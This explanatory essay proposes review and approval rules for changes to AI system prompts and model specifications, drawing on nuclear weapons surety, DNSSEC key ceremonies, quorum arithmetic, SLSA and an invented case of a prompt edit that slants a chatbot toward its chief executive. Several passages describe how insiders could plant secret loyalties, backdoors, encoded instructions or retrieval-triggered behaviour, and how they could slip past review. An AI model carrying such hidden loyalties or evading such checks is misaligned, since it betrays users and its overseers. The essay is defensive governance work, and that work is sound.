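Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed a second approver before releasing the system prompt it put out on a Sunday night to curb GPT-4o's flattery. Keeping someone on call seems a small burden, and an on-call approver could also have reviewed the edit made to Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning.

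### The Minot flight

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing the missiles carried dummy warheads. The crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. No one discovered the mistake until about 36 hours after the missiles were taken from storage, and during that time the weapons lacked the required security.

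Air Force investigators found that one crew after another had skipped or cut short a check, though nobody had set out to defeat the rules. Staff in the storage area did not examine all the missiles, the crew that towed them did not verify what they carried, and staff in the control centre did not look up their status. Before take-off, a navigator inspected only the missiles on one side of the aircraft, which did carry dummy warheads. Airmen had also replaced the formal schedule for tracking the missiles with an informal one, so the paperwork no longer matched what was in storage.

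Having several people present did not help, because people relied on checks that their colleagues had not made. Requiring more approvals for a model change could have the same effect, since a fifth approver who sees four signatures might assume that somebody has read the training data. A company should therefore ask whether each approver examined the change itself, and have approvers record what they looked at.

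Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force responded to the flight, and to a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan in 2006, by reorganising its nuclear forces. It planned a single command for nuclear-capable bombers and land-based missiles, and a headquarters office solely for nuclear matters. The command became Air Force Global Strike Command, which now issues the software procedures described above. The reforms gave particular people responsibility for work that had been scattered across the service.

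### One person at the top

All of these rules apply to people who store, maintain, move or launch the weapons, and none requires anyone to approve the president's decision to use them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the president is "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". The surety standard against deliberate launch likewise forbids launching "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority".

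Two launch officers authenticate an order to check that it is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. The president still depends on other people to transmit the order and carry it out. No adviser or officer has a formal veto over a lawful order, but officers have a duty to refuse one that is clearly illegal. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal.

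The main argument for this arrangement is speed. A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave a president only minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing that official or cutting off communications. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes a "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet one person's action or a mechanical fault must not be able to set them off. Supporters also value civilian control, because voters elect the president but not the generals.

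Critics reply that a president can be mistaken, ill, drunk or malicious, and that a false warning of attack is most dangerous when one person must judge it in minutes. Some also argue that starting a nuclear war without Congress violates its constitutional power to declare war. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to bar a president from launching a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war. The argument from speed is strong when missiles are already in flight, but it is much weaker against this bill, because a president choosing to strike first may have time to ask someone else.

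An AI company's chief executive has a weaker claim to such an exemption. He rarely needs to change a model within minutes, and when he does, restoring an approved version will often be enough. No enemy gains an advantage if he has to wait for a colleague. The argument from democratic control does not apply to him, because the public did not elect him and cannot vote him out.

A company that copied the nuclear rules unchanged would exempt its chief executive. Its engineers would need each other's approval, but its software would let the chief executive's orders through once it had confirmed who sent them. A rule meant to bind him must name him among the people whose changes need approval, and it must give approvers the right to refuse an order they know is genuine. Nuclear launch crews, by contrast, are trained to carry out an order once they have authenticated it.

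The missile rules contain one provision that a company could use to guard against its own leader. One officer in a launch centre may normally sleep on duty, but both must stay awake while an outsider is present, and a visitor's rank alone does not lift this requirement. The only exception is for certain senior commanders who hold a reliability certificate, have had no access to studies of unauthorised launch, do not know the current unlock codes and are the squadron's only visitor.

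The people bound by the missile rules also cannot easily loosen them. The Air Force may adopt rules stricter than the safety rules, but it may not adopt weaker ones or change the safety rules on its own. An under secretary of defense, who is outside the service, approves them. The Pentagon also shares responsibility for the weapons with the Department of Energy, whose *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) provides for "dual-Agency judgment" on surety. Both departments still answer to the president. The equivalent for an AI company's chief executive would be a review rule that he could tighten alone but could weaken only with the consent of someone he cannot dismiss.

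## Deciding which changes need approval and who may approve them

A designer has to sort changes by risk before deciding how many people must approve each kind, and which people. Nuclear rules can require a second person for almost every task because a mistake with a warhead is never trivial, but most edits to an AI model are trivial. If correcting a spelling mistake took as many approvals as changing whom the model obeys, staff would soon approve changes without reading them.

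### Sorting changes by risk

The first question about a change is how much it will affect. A line in one product's system prompt affects that product's users, while a sentence in a model specification can affect every later training run.

The next factor is how easily a change can be reversed. A company can restore an old prompt in minutes, but OpenAI needed about a day to bring back the earlier GPT-4o. If a model has already helped train its successor, restoring the old weights won't remove what the successor learned from it.

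The last consideration is how hard any harm would be to detect. Banerjee and Aarne rank types of deliberate model corruption this way. They worry least about a general political slant, because testers can find it by asking political questions repeatedly. Backdoors are harder to find, and a model that schemes for someone across many situations would be hardest of all. The company can review a change more lightly beforehand if any fault would be visible, since users will probably report it within days, but a hidden fault may never be discovered after release.

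The length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. The instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism in February 2025 was a single sentence.

The table proposes four tiers. Its numbers are a starting point for a designer to adjust, not an industry standard. The author of a change never counts as one of its approvers.

| Tier | Examples | Approvals | Minimum wait | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
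| Correction | Spelling, a dead link | 1 | None | Entry in the change log |
| Ordinary | Tone, format or length of answers in one product | 2 of 3 | Until broad tests finish | All staff, on release |
| Serious | Political or safety instructions, fine-tuning data, data filters, a new checkpoint | 2 of 3 in the department, plus 1 of 2 who report elsewhere | 3 days | All staff before release, the public on release |
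| Fundamental | Whom the model obeys, whose interests it favours, how it treats the company's leaders, the review rules themselves | 3 of 4 employees, plus 2 of 3 outsiders | 14 days | The board and the public, before release |

Where the exact wording of a safety instruction would help people evade it, the public notice can describe the change without quoting it.

Whoever decides which tier a change belongs to could avoid stricter review by misclassifying it. The body that keeps the internet's master signing key, described below, sorts amendments to its own rulebook in a similar way. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) lets the body's policy committee correct typing errors and web addresses without notice and make urgent security amendments at once, but requires it to publish notice of material amendments. However, the committee has "sole discretion"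 over what counts as material, and its members come from the organisations that the rulebook governs.

An AI company that copied this would let the people who want a change choose how closely others examine it. A safer rule would let any approver move a change up a tier but require the higher tier's approvers to agree before it moves down. Software can also set a minimum tier, for example by automatically sending any edit that names the company, its executives or its owner to the top tier.

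The lowest tier needs a narrow definition because an attacker would try to use it. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (Banerjee) includes among its threats a prompt with an instruction hidden in code, which colleagues could read without noticing the instruction. A correction should therefore only replace a wrong word or link with the right one, and any edit that adds text should go up a tier. An attacker could also split one large change into several small ones, so approvers should see each proposal alongside other recent edits to the same model. This would also have helped with the GPT-4o adjustments that looked harmless one at a time.

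### Choosing a quorum

A quorum is the number of approvals a change needs, often written as k of n named people. Raising k makes a bad change harder to pass, but also makes it more likely that no change can pass because too many approvers are ill or asleep.

Suppose each approver is available 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated. If a change needs approval from two particular people, both are available 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it needs approval from three, this falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

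Requiring approval from any two of three approvers works much better. All three are available 72.9% of the time. The chance that one particular approver is away while the other two are present is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%, so exactly one of the three is away 3 × 8.1% = 24.3% of the time. At least two are therefore available 97.2% of the time.

However, a spare approver can weaken the review. Suppose each approver independently passes a harmful change 10% of the time. If there are only two approvers and both must agree, the change gets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the author may try a third approver after one refuses, the change gets through whenever at least two of the three would pass it, which happens 2.8% of the time (2.7% for exactly two and 0.1% for all three).

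A company can avoid this by letting the spare approver stand in for someone who is absent but not for someone who has refused, which keeps the 97.2% availability and the 1% error rate. It should assign each change's two approvers by rota, so that the author can't wait until the strictest one is away. Approvers will sometimes refuse good changes, so an author should be able to appeal, most naturally to the next tier's approvers.

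By the same arithmetic, the quorum for serious changes can act about 96% of the time and the quorum for fundamental changes about 92%. These figures are for a single moment, and a two-week wait gives an absent approver time to return.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

The 1% figure is correct only if the two approvers make mistakes independently, which is often not the case inside a company. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared boss pressures every approver into complying. Both this figure and the 10% error rate are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own.

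With two approvers, the harmful change passes whenever the boss applies pressure, which is 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the approvers judge freely and pass it 1% of the time, which adds 0.95%. The total is 5.95%, almost six times the 1% rate for independent approvers.

Adding a third approver hardly helps. When all three judge freely, they let through only 0.1%, so the total is 5% + 0.095%, or about 5.1%. Even a hundred approvers could not bring it below 5%, because the pressure reaches all of them together.

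If someone outside the boss's control replaces one of the two colleagues, the remaining colleague passes the change 5% + (0.95 × 10%) = 14.5% of the time. The outsider passes it 10% of the time, whatever the boss does, so both pass it 14.5% × 10% = 1.45% of the time.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|
| Two people under no shared pressure | 1% |
| Two colleagues with the same boss | 5.95% |
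| Three colleagues with the same boss | 5.1% |
| Ten colleagues with the same boss | 5.0% |
| One colleague and one outsider | 1.45% |
| One colleague and one outsider who misses 30% of harmful changes | 4.35% |

The last row shows that the outsider can be less skilled than the colleague. With these inputs, an outsider who misses almost a third of harmful changes still protects users better than any number of extra colleagues, but one who misses half does not, because the total would then be 7.25%. Independence can make up for some lack of expertise, but the outsider must still be able to understand the change.

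If the boss wants the change, 5% is far too low. At 50%, two colleagues would pass a harmful change 50.5% of the time, and three would pass it 50.05% of the time. One colleague and one outsider would pass it 5.5% of the time.

Approvers can share sources of information as well as pressure. If two people rely on the same test results, or ask the same AI model to summarise a long change, both will miss whatever the tests or the model missed.

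They can also share a motive. Economists have tested this with games in which participants can take bribes. In one, from *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who took the bribe could then do the firm a favour that cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses were real money, taken from payments to other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

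In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. The two officials in a pair voted separately, saw each other's votes and voted again if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Schikora found that pairs of officials made more corrupt deals than individuals did. If the two officials had decided independently, pairs should have made no more than individuals, and probably fewer. In their messages, arguments about the officials' own profit displaced concern for others.

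Other experiments give a mixed picture. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared participants in China and Germany and also found more corruption among groups. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put two people on the side paying the bribe, which made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. All of these are games, and approvers at an AI company will rarely face an outright bribe. But they may well own company stock or have a bonus that depends on a launch, which gives them a shared reason to pass a profitable change.

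Several design choices follow from the arithmetic and the experiments:

- At least one approver for a serious change should report to a different manager from the author. This protects against a department head but not against the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answers, so fundamental changes need people from outside the company.
- The company should not tie an approver's bonus to the launch under review.
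- Each approver should record a decision before seeing anyone else's, and a refusal should stay in the log even if the approver later changes their mind. In Schikora's game, a reluctant official could give way in private.
- Approvers should have different expertise. One might know how the model was trained, another how people could misuse it, and a third what the company has promised its users. They are then less likely to overlook the same thing.

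An outsider is no more independent than an employee if the chief executive can dismiss them. A later section covers how to prevent such dismissals.

### A working quorum that includes outsiders

The internet already relies on a quorum of this kind. When someone types a web address, the Domain Name System (DNS) finds the right server. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so software can tell whether anyone altered the answer in transit. Each signature depends on one above it, up to a single master key for the DNS root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .com.

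Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps this master key. PTI belongs to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, and does the work known as IANA. A separate company, Verisign, holds the key that signs the root zone day to day. Four times a year, PTI's staff and a group of outsiders meet at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia, and use the master key to sign about three months' worth of Verisign's keys.

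Using the master key takes at least seven people in four roles. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two controllers each open a different safe. One safe holds the tamper-resistant devices that store the key, and the other holds locked boxes containing the credentials that activate those devices. Three of seven "crypto officers" then open their own boxes and insert their credentials one at a time.

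IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to be outsiders, drawn from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 of them, seven for each site, from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Seven more outsiders hold shares of a key for recovering the system after a disaster, and five of them must take part in a recovery. There are also 12 backups. Auditors may not belong to the quorum, and nobody who helps control the master key may help control Verisign's key.

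IANA chose these numbers to keep the chance that a dishonest group could misuse the key below one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest. A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Two people share each controller's job, and the chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 9.75%. One administrator and one witness each have a 5% chance of being dishonest. Multiplying the probabilities for all these roles gives about 9 in 100 million.

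That calculation assumes that people become dishonest independently, but the administrator, the witness and the controllers all work for the same organisation. If its leaders could make all four comply, only the crypto officers could prevent misuse, and the chance of it would rise about 40,000-fold, to 0.38%, or about 1 in 270. Nearly all the protection against a company's own leaders therefore comes from people outside the company.

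This precedent is a limited guide because of what crypto officers check and whom they vouch to. They assure other internet engineers that the ceremony follows its published script. They don't judge whether the entries in the root zone are wise, whereas someone approving a change to an AI model has to judge what the change will do.

The outsiders' control is also limited because their credentials stay in boxes inside IANA's building, and IANA's published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. Staff who forced open three boxes could probably activate the key without the officers. They would leave behind broken boxes, entry logs and video recordings, so the arrangement protects mainly against secret misuse.

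### When the outsiders could not come

The quorum also leaves plenty of room for absences. If each crypto officer were independently available 90% of the time, at least three of the seven could attend 99.98% of the time. According to its *Key Ceremony Roles*, IANA tries to bring at least four to each ceremony in case one cannot finish. But absences, like bad approvals, can have a shared cause. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept almost all of the officers at home at once.

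Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, quoted the options that IANA had prepared: go ahead with officers from around the world, choose another date and use only officers based in the United States, or hold the ceremony with staff alone. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes the modified ceremony held on 23 April. With the approval of ICANN's board, seven people carried it out on site while the outsiders took part by video and anyone could watch online.

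Kühne recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that four officers handed over their credentials to staff. ICANN had each set sent to a different employee. IANA postponed everything that could wait, including replacing officers, and signed nine months of keys so that it would not need another ceremony that year.

Olaf Kolkman, a crypto officer, told TechTarget that signing only three months ahead limits the damage if someone steals one of Verisign's keys. This exception allowed signing nine months ahead, which gives a thief longer to use a stolen key.

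An AI company should plan for times when outside approvers cannot attend in person by keeping them in different places and letting them examine and sign changes remotely. It should also decide beforehand who can excuse their absence. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) requires the operator's own management to consent to any departure from the normal controls during a disaster. That may suit an organisation concerned about earthquakes and burglary, but if the rule must also restrain executives, the outside approvers should give that consent.

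### What approval costs

Banerjee expects security measures of this kind to impose a "non-negligible productivity tax". The best evidence of how large this tax is comes from ordinary software development, where many companies require someone other than the author to approve each change, a practice known as segregation of duties.

*Streamlining change approval*, by the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that companies delivered software more slowly when changes needed approval from a senior manager or a board outside the team. DORA found no evidence that this approval made changes fail less often. It suggests that when approval is slow, teams save up their work and release it in larger batches, which are riskier. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls outside approval worse than having no approval process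 at all.

These findings are a serious reason not to send every prompt edit to a committee, but they are weaker evidence against requiring outside approval for fundamental changes. The researchers compared companies that had chosen their own processes, so troubled companies may have adopted heavier ones. They also counted changes that broke a service, such as an update that takes a website offline. A change that gave a model a secret loyalty would not be counted, because the model would keep working.

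DORA recommends review by a colleague, recorded in the software that developers already use and backed by automatic tests. It also warns that treating all changes alike leaves reviewers without enough time for the risky ones. The proposed tiers follow this advice for corrections and ordinary changes, which colleagues who know the work can approve within hours. Only changes that are rare and hard to undo may take days or weeks.

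Involving outsiders takes time even when everything goes well. ICANN starts planning each key ceremony six months ahead, which it can do because it knows when it will need the key. A company likewise usually knows well in advance that it wants to change whom its model obeys.

Banks accept the extra work of requiring several approvals for large payments. Citigroup's "six-eyes" policy, for example, required three people to review and execute each such transfer. In August 2020, while acting as agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, Citigroup still mistakenly sent lenders almost $900 million. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, wrote that the process "obviously failed in this instance". But he added, in the ruling quoted by Banking Dive, that the mistake was so unusual that the policy had "generally been successful".

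Furman's reasoning is fair, since a control that prevents most errors will still let some through. But we can't tell from one ruling how many errors the policy prevented. The aftermath also shows why reversibility matters. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Citigroup lost at trial in February 2021 and didn't win on appeal until September 2022, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

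DORA suggests that companies track how long changes wait for approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need it. If ordinary edits routinely wait for days, a company should train more approvers before it considers lowering the quorum.

### Emergency changes

Sometimes a model is doing harm and the company needs an emergency procedure because it can't wait for the usual quorum. But that procedure is also the easiest way around review, because anyone in a hurry can call a change urgent. The safest approach is to limit what people can do in an emergency and to make any changes they make temporary.

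| Emergency action | Who may take it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a recent approved version, or switch a feature off | Any one person on call | Staff review it the next working day |
| Publish new instructions | Two people on call who report to different managers | The instructions expire after 72 hours unless the normal quorum ratifies them |
| Make a fundamental change | Nobody | The author uses the normal procedure |

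One person can safely restore an earlier version because a quorum has already approved it. But they should only be able to choose from recent versions that the company did not withdraw for a fault. Otherwise, they could deliberately restore an old prompt that was worse.

For new instructions, the software that publishes prompts should enforce the deadline. If it only sends a reminder, a busy company will let the emergency text become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the text expires automatically, its supporters have to persuade a quorum to keep it. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o within about two days of issuing its Sunday-night prompt, so 72 hours should usually be enough.

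The expiry of an emergency change can cause harm if it restores the version that led to the emergency. The person who declares the emergency should mark that version as withdrawn, and the software should return to the last approved version that hasn't been withdrawn. If there isn't one, the feature should stay off until a quorum approves a replacement.

Ratification should require the same quorum the change would have needed at the start, not counting the two people who approved it on call. If the quorum refuses or does not respond in time, nobody may republish the same text as a new emergency. Without that rule, two cooperative employees could renew a prompt every three days indefinitely.

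Under IANA's practice statement, each signature made with the master key on Verisign's keys is valid for at most 21 days, so the effect of any one signing ceremony expires automatically. An urgent amendment to the statement takes effect as soon as the committee publishes it, but the amendment procedure sets no date for it to lapse. An AI company should make its emergency prompts expire automatically, as the signatures do.

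The company also has to decide who may declare an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assigns a committee to decide which emergency procedure applies, and sets the operator a goal of restoring essential functions within 48 hours. A chatbot that is insulting thousands of people needs a faster response, so the employees on call should be able to declare an emergency themselves. The company should tell all staff and its outside approvers immediately, and publish how many emergencies it declares each quarter.

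A rising count of emergency changes may mean staff are using emergencies to avoid review, or that normal review is too slow. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. With approvers on call around the clock, an urgent edit to a prompt's tone or length could go through the ordinary tier in the time it takes to run the tests.

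## Reviewing changes to system prompts and model specifications

A quorum rule is binding only if software prevents anyone from publishing a change without a quorum. Programmers already use such software. A version control system stores a set of files, called a repository, keeps every past version, and records who made each change and when. System prompts and model specifications are text files, so a company can store them the way it stores code.

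The company publishes from one copy of the files, usually called the main branch. An engineer who wants to change something edits a separate branch and proposes merging her edits into the main one. The software then shows her colleagues a diff, a comparison of the two versions with a minus sign beside each deleted line and a plus sign beside each new one. Her colleagues comment, ask for corrections, and approve or refuse the change, a process programmers call code review.

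Developers can skip code review unless the company protects the main branch, which makes the software reject any change that doesn't meet set conditions, such as two approvals. The company also needs a way to show that the protection was on when a particular change went in. According to xAI, someone got around its review process in May 2025.

### The four levels of SLSA

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open standard for producing this kind of evidence. *Source*, part of SLSA version 1.2, sets four levels for how an organisation manages its source files, each adding to the one below.

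| Level | What the organisation must do | What this would mean for a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the files in version control | Each version of the prompt has its own identifier |
| 2 | Preserve an unbroken history and record how each version came about | The record shows who made each edit and which controls were on |
| 3 | Enforce its own rules through software, without gaps | The software blocks an edit that has not passed the required tests |
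| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | Nobody can alter the published prompt alone |

From Level 2 up, the system must create the record at the time of the change. A later explanation, such as Babuschkin's account of the instruction that shielded Musk, would not qualify.

SLSA lets an organisation delete material from the history to meet legal or privacy requirements. It recommends that the software require an administrator and at least one other trusted person for each deletion, but the organisation may keep the log of deletions private. So someone could erase an embarrassing prompt edit by citing legal advice. An AI company could guard against this by telling its outside approvers about every deletion and the reason for it.

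Two-party review is the most disputed part of the standard. SLSA's developers, describing their work on a draft, said they had earlier deferred it for lack of agreement. They brought it back because it was the strongest control against many kinds of tampering with source files. Large companies often adopt it early, but a project with a single maintainer can't, so the developers made it the top level so that small projects could still meet the other three.

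### What Level 4 asks of reviewers

SLSA defines a trusted person as someone the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so their change needs only one independent approval, while a change by anyone else needs two. In the four-tier scheme above, authors never count towards the required approvals, and one approval is enough only for a spelling correction.

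A colleague must approve the final revision of a change. If the author adds a line after approval, the colleague must review that line too. Otherwise, the author could get approval for a harmless edit and then add a harmful one without review.

Approval also covers only one context, such as one branch of a repository. Moving approved text to another context requires another review, except for well-understood automatic merges. SLSA lets each project define its contexts. For a prompt, a sensible context would be one product, one audience and one model. An instruction to be playful may suit adults but not teenagers, and a new model may respond differently to the same words.

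Reviewers must also see clearly what will result if they accept the change. For plain text, SLSA requires a readable comparison of the old and new versions, but this does not expose instructions written in a secret code. Banerjee considers encoded instructions a much more plausible way to plant a secret loyalty than plain ones, which an attacker would have to hide from everyone except his allies. The attacker would first have to fine-tune a model to understand the code. To guard against encoded instructions, reviewers should reject any string whose purpose its author can't explain, and the review software should display characters that are normally invisible.

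If someone switches a control off and changes go in meanwhile, the control's record of continuous use restarts from a later version, and SLSA's claims do not cover earlier ones. This is a problem for prompts because old text stays in force, and a sentence added during the lapse will not show up as new in any later diff. After a lapse, and when a company first adopts the rule, its approvers should read and approve the whole prompt.

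### When AI drafts or merges a change

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI model cannot supply either of the two agreements, but it can still write the text. If a trusted engineer submits a sentence that a model drafted and a trusted colleague approves it, the change satisfies Level 4 even if the engineer barely read it and only the colleague examined it. A safer rule would count approvals only from people who did not ask the model for the draft. A rule that never counts an author's own approval already has this effect.

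The standard also has an exception for trusted robots, which are automated programs that the organisation has authorised to act in defined contexts. The organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a rule, for example by letting it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project relies on, and programs that move code between repositories. The standard requires that no single person be able to influence such a robot's identity or code.

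An AI agent would have difficulty meeting that condition. Its behaviour depends on its weights and its own prompt as well as its code, and instructions hidden in a proposed change could sway it. If the agent runs on the company's own model, whoever last changed that model may have influenced how the agent reviews the next change. A simple program can safely restore the last approved prompt, but a company should not let any robot add new text without human review.

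### Who controls the controls

Under SLSA, the process for making changes is "determined solely by that repository's owner", meaning the organisation. The organisation also decides what the software is for and administers the controls. Level 4 is supposed to prevent one person from subverting the organisation's intent, but a chief executive can usually define that intent, and can also tell an administrator to reduce the number of required approvals. The record would show the new settings, but the company would still be free to adopt them.

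SLSA requires that anyone with permission to see a version of the files can also see the attestations about how that version was produced. A company that publishes its prompts from a repository that meets the standard must therefore let readers check the review too, but a company that keeps its prompts private doesn't have to show outsiders that evidence.

### An example from proposal to release

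Larkfield is an invented AI company, and Tom Ferris is its chief executive. On day 1, a communications manager proposes adding a sentence to the system prompt of Larkfield's chatbot. The approvers see this comparison:

```
  When users ask about a public figure, report praise and
  criticism in proportion to the evidence.
+ For questions about Larkfield or its leadership, prefer
+ official company statements to press reports, which are
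+ often inaccurate.
```

She gives the reason as "fewer false claims about staff" and labels the change ordinary. In practice, the new sentence would make the chatbot trust Ferris's press office over a newspaper investigating him, though it doesn't name him and contains no instruction to praise him.

The software detects the company's name and moves the proposal to the fundamental tier. It now needs three of four employee approvers and two of three outsiders, a wait of 14 days, and notice to the board and the public. The approvers ask her:

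- Who asked for this, and does that person benefit from it?
- Which false claims has the chatbot made? (She supplies six. Four turn out to be accurate reports that the company disliked.)
- Would Larkfield apply the same rule to the head of a rival company?
- Does it conflict with anything the company has promised users?
- Would a narrower edit fix the real errors?

Meanwhile, a tester outside the communications department writes 400 questions about Ferris and 400 similar ones about other chief executives. A fair answer to each would mention some well-documented criticism. The tester runs them all under the current prompt and then under the proposed one, including any text that other software adds to each prompt.

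OpenAI builds tests of its Model Spec in a comparable way. Models such as GPT-5 help write the test questions, and at least one researcher checks each question. Another model grades the answers using a short rubric that states the crux of the question. With Larkfield's rubric, the grading model would check whether the answer mentions the criticism, and people would check a sample of the grades in case the grading model shares the chatbot's bias.

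These are the invented results, including those for a later revision:

| Prompt | Mentions the criticism of Ferris | Mentions the criticism of other executives |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 82% | 84% |
| Proposed | 31% | 83% |
| Revised | 81% | 84% |
| Revised, tested in the live product | 82% | 83% |

Under the proposed prompt, the figure for Ferris falls by 51 points and the figure for the others falls by one, so the new sentence accounts for a drop of about 50 points. With 400 answers per prompt, a difference of less than about five points could be due to chance. The one-point drop under the revised prompt is therefore not evidence of harm, but the test could also miss a real slant of two or three points. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 11,000 answers per prompt.

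On day 5, two employee approvers refuse. Under the quorum rules above, that ends the proposal. The manager submits a new version on day 8:

```
  When users ask about a public figure, report praise and
  criticism in proportion to the evidence.
+ Check factual claims about any company or executive,
+ including Larkfield and its leaders, against primary
+ documents where possible.
```

This version treats everyone alike. Earlier approvals don't carry over, and the tests and the 14-day wait begin again. It stays in the fundamental tier because it still names the company. The required approvers approve it, and the software publishes it on day 22. Staff confirm that the running text matches the approved text, and the tester repeats the questions in the live product, as an ordinary user would.

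The record contains:

| Stage | What the log keeps |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Both versions of the text, the author, who asked for the change, any AI help, the author's label and the tier the software assigned |
| Tests | The questions, the model used, the complete text it received, the scores and who checked them |
| Decisions | Each approver's name, what they examined, their decision and their reason, including the two refusals |
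| Release | The time, the identifier of the approved version and the results from the live product |

The approvers never had to decide whether the manager meant to protect Ferris. But if he had privately asked her for the sentence, she would have had to name him in the log or enter a false answer under her own name.

A more careful author would have avoided the words the software looks for. For example, a rule to "prefer first-hand statements about technology founders" would also help Ferris, but it could pass as an ordinary change. Larkfield should therefore run its questions about executives on every prompt edit that adds text, however the edit is labeled.

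### Text that reaches the model by other routes

Even if a company fully protects its main prompt file, the text its model reads can change in several other ways, and each needs its own controls. For example, xAI blamed obsolete code outside the model for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025.

| Route | Example | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-specific prompts | A version written for one government department | Each customer's text, as a separate context |
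| Feature switches | A switch that turns on a shopping assistant and its instructions | The switch, by as many people as its text would need |
| Other settings | How long the model reasons before answering | The new value and the products it affects |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages the model searches before it answers | The permitted sources and the software that ranks them |
| Memory and tool descriptions | Notes about a user, or instructions for using a search engine | The template, though not each user's private notes |

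Settings can go wrong without anyone editing a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026. It also unintentionally shortened the Extended setting, which users choose for more careful reasoning, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI did not explain how this happened. Comparing every setting before and after the change might have shown a reviewer that Extended had changed too.

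Ten feature switches that each add or remove a paragraph can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different prompts, and approvers can't read them all. The company can instead record the complete text sent to the model, test the combinations that users receive most often, and sample the rest at random. Some of these records will contain private conversations, so the company should restrict access to them.

Retrieved documents can act like instructions. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Banerjee describes an attacker who fine-tunes a trigger into a model and then gets its search system to retrieve a document containing that trigger, while the prompt stays clean. He recommends that audits cover the whole system, not only the model.

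A company may have to keep its customers' system prompts confidential. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promised further transparency when the company significantly adapts its models' behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. The promise covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so it might not cover a version built for a ministry. The outside approvers could read such a version's prompt under a duty of confidentiality, even where the public can't.

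### Why a specification acts only after training

If the manager had instead added her first sentence to Larkfield's model specification, the chatbot would have answered as before until Larkfield trained a new checkpoint on examples and rankings based on the new wording and deployed it.

Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss showed that a model can absorb a document in this way during training. He got Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training. The full constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. A reviewer who read only that prompt would have missed most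 of the company's written guidance.

Because of this delay, a specification needs two reviews. Approvers can judge the wording before training, but they can judge its effect only in the trained model, which will also reflect many other changes. To isolate the effect of one sentence, a company could train two small models on specifications that differ only in that sentence and compare their answers. A small model may respond differently from a large one, so the finished model needs testing as well. If the company later deletes the sentence, its effect on the model will remain until further training removes it.

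Tests of the finished model also catch failures that nobody intended. OpenAI says its models do not fully match its Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples.

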